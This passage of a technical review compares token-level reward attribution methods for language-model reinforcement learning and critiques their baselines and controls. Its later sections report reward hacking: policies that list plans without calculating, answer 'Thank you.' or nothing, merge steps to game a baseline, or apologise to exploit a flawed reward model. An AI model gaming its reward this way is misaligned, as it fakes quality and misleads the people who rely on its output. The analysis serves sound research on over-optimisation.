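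| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 |

RED did best in every row, though its lead on summaries with LLaMA is negligible. The differences were again smaller when a judge compared the answers than when the reward model scored them. On questions with LLaMA, RED's lead of 2.02 points over the sparse-reward policy predicts a win rate of about 88%. When GPT-4 compared the two policies' answers, it chose RED's in 33.0% of cases and the sparse-reward policy's in 19.5%, and called the rest ties, so RED won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Twenty human participants also chose RED's answers more often, by 42.0% to 23.5%.

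The results were less consistent when Li and colleagues trained on separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. With Llama 3 and a simple average of the two rewards, RED reduced harm but lowered the helpfulness score from 14.87 to 14.24. With LLaMA and the RLOO training algorithm instead, RED raised helpfulness but cut the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%.

RLOO has no value model and judges each response against other responses to the same prompt. On questions with LLaMA, RED improved the RLOO score by only 0.33 points, compared with 2.02 under PPO. This fits the earlier argument that RED's benefit should come largely through the value model, although Li and colleagues say the gain is smaller because RLOO depends on which responses it happens to sample. On the training prompts, the sparse reward scored higher than RED under RLOO, at 1.26 against 0.30.

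Li and colleagues did not test an even split of the full score, but they ran two related controls. In one, they added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the total noise at the last token, so the sum stayed the same. RED beat the sparse reward even at the strongest noise setting, where the noise varied as much as the rewards.

This experiment is the closest any of the four papers comes to a shuffled-share control, but the noisy shares still contain the original ones. When independent noise has the same spread as the shares, the noisy shares have a correlation of about 0.7 with the originals. The noise also averages zero whatever the policy writes, so it makes each update less precise without changing the average direction. The experiment therefore shows that RED tolerates imprecise rewards, but it doesn't test an attribution that consistently rewards the wrong tokens.

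In the other control, Li and colleagues restored the original total by spreading the prompt's score evenly over the response. The test reward fell from 3.475 to 2.772, still well above the sparse reward's 1.455. They take the drop as evidence that leaving out the prompt's score helps. But both versions use exactly the same prefix changes and scored almost the same on training prompts, at 3.345 and 3.339. Test reward can therefore differ by 0.70 without any change in which tokens the reward model seems to reward. The table gives no intervals, so the difference may also be partly chance.

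Li and colleagues asked twenty people whether RED's token rewards looked reasonable, and the raters approved 97% of them. This suggests that the rewards are plausible but doesn't test whether they are faithful.

### Making the shuffled-share control strict enough

A shuffle gives each token an equal chance of getting any of the shares. Averaged over all possible shuffles, each token of "Canberra, I think" would get 0.5, so shuffled shares are an even split with added noise. Attributed shares could train a better policy than shuffled shares just because they are less noisy. Unless they also beat the even split, the result is little evidence that it matters which tokens get the credit.

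Shuffling also removes any pattern in where the large shares usually fall. Attention often puts credit near the end of a response, much like the sparse reward. If late credit suits the training settings, attention shares would outperform shuffled ones even if they had nothing to do with the words. To rule this out, a researcher could divide each response's reward using the shares computed for a different response of the same length. The credit would then fall in typical places but would no longer match the text.

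A further control could give each word its average share of the reward across many responses. If that trained policies equally well, the benefit would come from giving some words more reward than others in general, such as "excellent" more than "the", and it would be unnecessary to work out what each word did in its context.

All of these runs would need the same policy, prompts and drift penalty, with enough repetitions to detect small differences. In Chan and colleagues' training averages on dialogue, attention scored only 0.11 points higher than the even split, and the noise in a few runs could easily hide a difference that small.

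### The case that attribution adds real information

The best evidence comes from Chan and colleagues' experiments with film reviews. Splitting the reward evenly across tokens made training worse, and splitting it by the policy's attention did no better than the sparse reward. Only splitting it by the reward model's attention gave a clear gain. The reward model, a classifier, started from the same GPT-2 model as the policy, so the difference most likely comes from what the classifier learned about sentiment.

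Increasing the weight on the attention shares also raised the reward steadily, and the result was best when they replaced the sparse reward completely. Giving more of the reward early doesn't explain this improvement, because an even split also does that, and on this task it did worse than the sparse reward.

SCAR's results on summaries support the same conclusion. The even split gained 0.08 points over the sparse reward and SCAR gained 2.75, so almost none of SCAR's advantage came from rewarding every token. Shapley values depend on how the reward model scores different parts of the text, so they very likely contain some useful information about it. They can be informative enough to help training even if blank spaces distort some individual shares.

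### The case against

The evidence for attributed rewards is strongest on the sentiment task, which least resembles ordinary preference training. A sentiment classifier responds to words such as "powerful" and "moving", so credit is easy to assign. A reward model for dialogue has to score relevance and helpfulness, which may not belong to particular words. On dialogue, Chan and colleagues found that splitting the reward evenly worked nearly as well as splitting it by attention.

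Differences between experiments are also as large as many of the reported gains. Cao and colleagues and Koo and colleagues used the same reward model for dialogue and 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policies, yet their sparse-reward baselines scored 6.93 and 5.94, respectively, on test prompts. That 0.99-point gap is larger than SCAR's gain of 0.38 over the sparse reward or the best mixture's gain of 0.64. Using the same settings for every method within a paper doesn't remove the problem, because a learning rate that suits one way of distributing the reward may not suit another.

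Attention shares have had the most independent tests, and the results conflict. Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both found that attention shares beat the sparse reward on dialogue. Li and colleagues found that the sparse reward did better in all six of their comparisons, four with PPO and two with RLOO. On questions with Llama 3, their attention-trained policy ended slightly below its starting point. Li and colleagues blame inaccurate attention weights but didn't test the weights' accuracy, and poor settings could have had the same effect.

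Finally, almost all the comparisons with an even split use the score that the policies were trained to raise. Judges in these papers compared responses from policies trained on attributed rewards with those from the starting policy or from policies trained on the sparse reward or other attributions, but never with those from policies trained on an even split. There is therefore no direct evidence that people would prefer the responses of a policy trained on attributed rewards to those of one trained on an even split.

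## Can the choice of attribution rule make training worse?

Two of the gradient-based papers from 2026 varied the rule for computing token rewards while keeping the policy, the data and the training algorithm the same. In both, policies trained with some of the rules were no better overall than policies trained without attribution, and were a few points worse on some tests. A 2025 study of step rewards found a much larger effect. Training collapsed within 25 steps under one rule for adding up credit, but not under another that used the same reward model.

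### How much P2T's redistribution adds

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tests it on seven mathematics benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each problem. Before GRPO training, the model averages 27.3%.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward (is the final answer correct?) | 48.0% |
| Outcome reward plus step rewards | 50.6% |
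| Outcome reward plus step rewards redistributed by P2T | 53.8% |

The first gain, of 2.6 points, comes from adding the process reward model. Only the remaining 3.2 points can come from attribution. The paper's main results, average gains of 2.5 to 9.4 points over the outcome reward across five models, combine the two effects.

The same problem affects an experiment on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model that had already had outcome-based training. Further training with P2T raised its accuracy by 6.8 points on one benchmark and 12.1 on another. The paper attributes these gains largely to the finer rewards, because the training problems were not new. But the process reward model was a new source of information, and the paper reports no run that continued training with step rewards alone.

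The comparison between 50.6% and 53.8% is stronger evidence than most of the PPO results, because the benchmarks check answers for correctness and a policy can't do well just by scoring highly on the reward model. The middle row is also very close to an even split. Spreading P2T's extra reward, which is half the step reward by default, evenly over a 100-token step would raise each token's reward by only 0.5%.

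Redistribution adds only 0.5% to the total reward in a 100-token step, so it is surprising that it accounts for more than half of P2T's gain over the outcome reward. This could happen if a few tokens receive most of the extra reward. For example, a token with half of the step's total weight would get 1.25 times the step reward.

But if so, we might expect the strength of the redistribution to matter, and it made little difference. Raising η, which sets the size of the extra amount, from 0 to 0.25 improved accuracy by 2.9 points, but the four settings tested from 0.25 to 1 all gave accuracy between 53.2% and 53.8%. The paper takes this as a sign that the method is robust. The run with η at 0 may instead have happened to go badly.

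The paper reports no repeat runs or error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the 3.2-point gain is more than noise. Three of the seven benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. By a rough calculation, sampling eight answers per problem gives the overall average a standard error of about half a point. The gain is much larger than that, but differences between training runs could add considerably more noise.

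### Four reference inputs

The researchers tried four choices for the reference input that stands in for a token.

| Reference input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average embedding of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| No redistribution | 50.6% |

With the end-of-turn token as the reference, the policy scored 0.3 points lower than with step rewards alone. That gap is too small to show harm, but the poor choice of reference eliminated the apparent benefit of attribution.

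The paper says a reference should be neutral within the response, but the end-of-turn token marks a completed response, which is what the process reward model scores. It also says the zero vector and the average embedding are artificial inputs, which may make the first-order estimate less reliable.

These explanations describe how the reward model would react to a real replacement, but P2T never makes one. It estimates the effect from the reference's embedding and the gradient at the original response. The paper's account therefore assumes, without checking, that these estimates track the effects of real replacements.

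Approximation error alone probably doesn't explain the ranking either. If embeddings have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, replacing a token with padding moves its embedding about 1.4 times as far as replacing it with zeros. The error grows with distance, so the estimate for padding should then be less accurate, but padding trained the better policy.

A simpler possibility is that some references make the weights nearly equal. For the earlier estimates of 1.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, P2T's weights were 60%, 5%, 10% and 25%. If another reference raises every estimate by 5, the weights become 30%, 25%, 23% and 22%, close to an even split. If using an end-of-turn token as the reference shifted the estimates in this way, accuracy would be about the same as with no redistribution, as it was in the experiment. The paper doesn't report how concentrated the weights were, which would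 help to test this.

The four results give little evidence about which attribution is most faithful, because changing the reference changes what the attribution measures about the reward model. For example, replacing a word in the middle of a calculation with an end-of-turn token might really lower the score a lot. An attribution that predicted this drop would be faithful for that replacement, even if it were useless for training.

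### Signs and reward models

The signed version of P2T reached 52.6%, compared with 53.8% for the version that ignores signs. If the estimates are accurate, the signed rewards describe the reward model better, even though training on them produced a slightly worse policy.

The paper suggests that positive and negative terms don't cancel out within a step. When attributions keep their signs, the extra rewards in a step can add up to anything from minus half to plus half of the step reward, so two steps with the same score can receive different totals. In a 100-token step, however, this changes the total by at most 0.5% in either direction.

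Wrong signs could also explain the result. If a small estimate has a large error, its sign may be wrong, and the signed rule could then penalise a helpful token. Taking absolute values avoids this mistake because estimates of 0.1 and −0.1 both become 0.1.

The result is uncertain because the 1.2-point gap is less than twice the rough standard error for a difference between two such averages, and because the paper's two versions describe different comparisons as the source of the figures.

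The choice of process reward model mattered about as much as the choice of reference. P2T reached 53.8% with ReasonFlux-PRM, 52.4% with a Qwen model and 50.0% with a Skywork model. If training becomes unstable, the paper recommends first checking that the reward model's judgements are reliable. It doesn't report results for the Qwen and Skywork models without redistribution, so P2T may have improved training with those models, made no difference or made it worse.

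The paper also compares P2T with SPRO and PRIME, which learn token rewards instead of attributing an existing score. On six mathematics and coding benchmarks, P2T averaged 40.7%, SPRO 38.4%, PRIME 36.0% and the outcome reward alone 33.5%. Only P2T uses a separately trained process reward model, so its lead may come from that model as well as from the attribution.

### Grad2Reward's results

Zhang and colleagues tested Grad2Reward on questions that have no single correct answer. Their four datasets cover health conversations (HealthBench), medicine (RaR-Medicine), research questions (ResearchQA) and science (RaR-Science). A frozen copy of the policy served as the judge during training, while two larger language models graded the final responses.

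The researchers trained three policies and evaluated each on the four datasets with two graders, which gives 24 comparisons. Grad2Reward beat ordinary GRPO in all 24, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. It also beat RuscaRL, another method for training on lists of criteria, in 20 of them. When the researchers used RLOO instead of GRPO, Grad2Reward still led by 0.4 to 5.0 points. It matched GRPO's performance in a little over half as many training steps.

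The models that graded the final responses were different from the training judge, so overfitting to that judge can't explain all of these gains. But the graders used the same kind of criteria as the judge, so a policy could score higher by covering more of the criteria without becoming more accurate.

One of the paper's examples raises this concern. A user asks which drug to take to prevent malaria, and the paper praises the trained policy's answer for its accuracy. The answer says that chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two parasites it names as the main causes of malaria, but then describes chloroquine as effective against most strains. The untrained or GRPO-trained alternative also has faults, and one example isn't enough to tell how common such errors are.

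### A mislabelled baseline

The ablation is more informative about the choice of rule. In it, Zhang and colleagues compared gradient times embedding with two rules that use only the size of the gradient. One uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, and the other uses the L2 norm, which is the gradient's ordinary length. For a gradient of (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5.

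The "Vanilla-GRPO" baseline in the ablation table, which both norm rules beat easily on all four datasets, has scores identical to those of the untrained model in the paper's main table. The table below instead uses the correct GRPO scores from the main results. The policy is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the averages are simple means of the four scores.

| Rule | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
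|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| GRPO without attribution | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| L1 norm | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| L2 norm | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

Both norm rules did worse than trained GRPO on HealthBench and RaR-Science and better on the other two datasets, and their averages are within half a point of GRPO's. So the corrected comparison doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that any dense reward based on gradients gives a richer signal than the sparse reward. It does support their choice of gradient times embedding, which beat GRPO on every dataset and by 2.9 points on average.

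Because the norm rules ignore whether a token supported the verdict, a phrase that counted strongly against it can receive a large share of the reward. With gradient times embedding, such a phrase should get a negative estimate, which the softmax turns into a small share. So a rule that uses the sign did better here, the opposite of the result in P2T.

The ablation may also have changed how concentrated the rewards were. Zhang and colleagues kept the rest of the method the same, but the norms differ greatly in scale. For a gradient with 1,500 coordinates of equal size, the L1 norm is about 39 times the L2 norm. At the same softmax temperature, the L1 rule would tend to put much more of the reward on a few tokens than the L2 rule would. The norm rules might have done better if each had its own temperature.

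The mathematics experiments don't isolate the effect of attribution either. Grad2Reward scored highest or tied for highest on five of six benchmarks, against three methods that use process reward models. But its mathematics version also adds an outcome reward model's score to the reward at the last token. The published comparison includes no policy trained on that score alone, so the outcome reward model could account for much of the lead.

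### Accurate step scores and a collapsed policy

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that a credit rule can damage training. Its rewards come from a process reward model, so they are learned scores for whole steps, not attributions. The paper compares two ways of turning those scores into credit. The usual rule, reward-to-go, gives each step the sum of the scores from that step onward. The alternative, PURE, gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps.

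The table shows an invented solution with two planning steps followed by two incorrect calculations. It leaves out the baseline and the drift penalty.

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Second planning step | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| First wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Second wrong calculation | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

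The reward model has correctly scored both calculations as bad. Even so, the sum makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, and a policy can raise its total by planning without attempting the calculation. Cheng and colleagues observed this behavior. In one of their examples, the policy lists seven steps for evaluating a trigonometric expression but never substitutes any numbers.

In practice, they approximate the minimum with a softmax that gives low scores more weight:

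new reward for step i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

When the temperature T is low, the worst step gets nearly all the weight. The sum of the new rewards from any step onward is then approximately the value the minimum rule gives, so the training code needs no other change.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Giving the policy an additional reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. Under the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved policy reached 49.3% with process rewards alone and 53.3% with the additional reward.

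The minimum rule delayed policies from exploiting the reward model but didn't stop them. In the runs that used process rewards alone, the policies eventually learned to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. In one run this began at step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The 49.3% figure doesn't reflect this, because Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run.

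They explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether more text follows. It can therefore give "Thank you." a high score as a harmless step even when the solution is missing. Mixing in rewards for correct answers largely prevented this.

A different rule for the baseline caused another failure. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step, the policy learned to write its whole solution as one very long step by leaving out the blank lines that marked the boundaries between steps.

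### Which token rewards share the problem

Training collapses under the sum rule because the policy can increase the total by adding well-scored steps. The policy can't do this under Attention Based Credit or SCAR, because their shares always add up to the score of the complete response. Extra planning raises the total only if it raises that score. RED offers similar protection, because its total differs from that score only by a constant for each prompt. An irrelevant "Thank you." therefore still gets the low score that the reward model should give it as a full answer.

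P2T has less protection because it adds process rewards to the outcome advantage, so a well-scored step in a wrong solution can still be reinforced. Unlike the sum rule, it doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. It also uses the outcome reward on every problem, whereas Cheng and colleagues had answers for only a tenth of theirs in the mixed runs. The P2T paper reports no collapse, but tokens in extra planning steps can earn positive rewards, so the method depends on the outcome reward to discourage unproductive planning.

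A fixed total removes one way of exploiting the reward model, but it can't correct a mistake in the score itself.

### Over-optimising the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. The policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way that people don't want.

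The broader pattern is called over-optimisation. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a stronger "gold-standard" reward model. The policy's score from the imperfect model keeps rising, but the quality that score was supposed to measure levels off or falls. They found the same pattern when they generated several responses and chose the highest-scoring one, so over-optimisation doesn't require reinforcement learning or any particular way of assigning credit.

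Attributed rewards could make over-optimisation worse because they are designed to raise the reward model's score more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say there is a real risk that the policy will overfit to the reward model. They found no more over-optimisation than with the sparse reward, but write that they "have not explored this fully". They suggest studying how their method works with an ensemble of reward models, whose disagreements could show which token rewards to trust less.

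Chan and colleagues also compare the reward with the policy's drift from the reference model. At almost every amount of drift, the policy trained on attention shares had a higher reward than the one trained on the sparse reward. The sparse-reward policy drifted too far and then partly returned, while the attention-trained policy followed a smoother path. They interpret this as better optimisation, because the attention-trained policy changed less for the reward it gained.

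However, the vertical axis of that comparison is the reward model's own score, so a policy that had found an efficient way to exploit the reward model would also gain a lot of reward with little drift. To tell exploitation from real improvement, a second reward model or human judges would have to score the same policies. The judge's preference for the attention-trained dialogue policy suggests that its gains were not all exploitation, but it covers only one comparison at the end of training.

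SCAR and RED raise similar doubts, because their gains were smaller in judges' evaluations than in reward-model scores. Even if their policies did exploit the reward model, attribution may not have been the cause. A policy trained with sparse rewards to the same score might have exploited the model just as much.

### Faithful credit can teach a flaw faster

If a reward model mistakenly rewards apologies, a faithful attribution will assign that reward to the tokens of the apology. This helps a developer find the flaw, but it also gives the policy a clearer signal to exploit it.

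As a rough example, suppose a closing apology adds 2 points to a response's score, everything before it varies the score with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the value model hasn't yet learned to predict any of this variation. Under the sparse reward, the apology's reward-to-go is the whole score, so training would need about 32 responses with the apology and 32 without it for the 2-point difference to reach twice its standard error. If an attribution isolated the apology's contribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, training would need about two of each.

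With PPO, the reward-to-go of an apology at the start of a response is the total score under both the sparse reward and a fixed-total attribution, so the attribution doesn't directly raise the apology's advantage. P2T adds each token's reward directly to that token's advantage, so it could speed up learning wherever in the response the flaw appears.

An unfaithful attribution could accidentally slow the policy's learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If it gave a closing apology no credit and spread the 2 points over earlier words, the apology would have the same reward-to-go as any other closing with no credit. Training would then do little to reinforce the apology directly, even though the highest-scoring responses would still include it. An attribution that fails to show some of the reward model's mistakes could therefore lead to better training results.

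The PURE experiments offer some indirect evidence that faster learning and exploitation go together. Runs with process rewards reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps as the run with outcome rewards. In every run that relied on process rewards alone, the policy eventually exploited the reward. But these runs also replaced a check of the final answer with a learned reward model, so we can't tell whether the frequent rewards or the reward model's mistakes caused the exploitation.

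A researcher could isolate the effect of attribution by planting a known flaw in the reward model, such as a bonus for apologies, and training separate policies on the sparse reward, an even split of the same score, and attributed shares of it. Counting apologies throughout training would show which policy learned the flaw first. Independent judges would also need to compare the policies at equal reward-model scores, because a method that only learns faster will reach every score sooner, including those where quality starts to fall.
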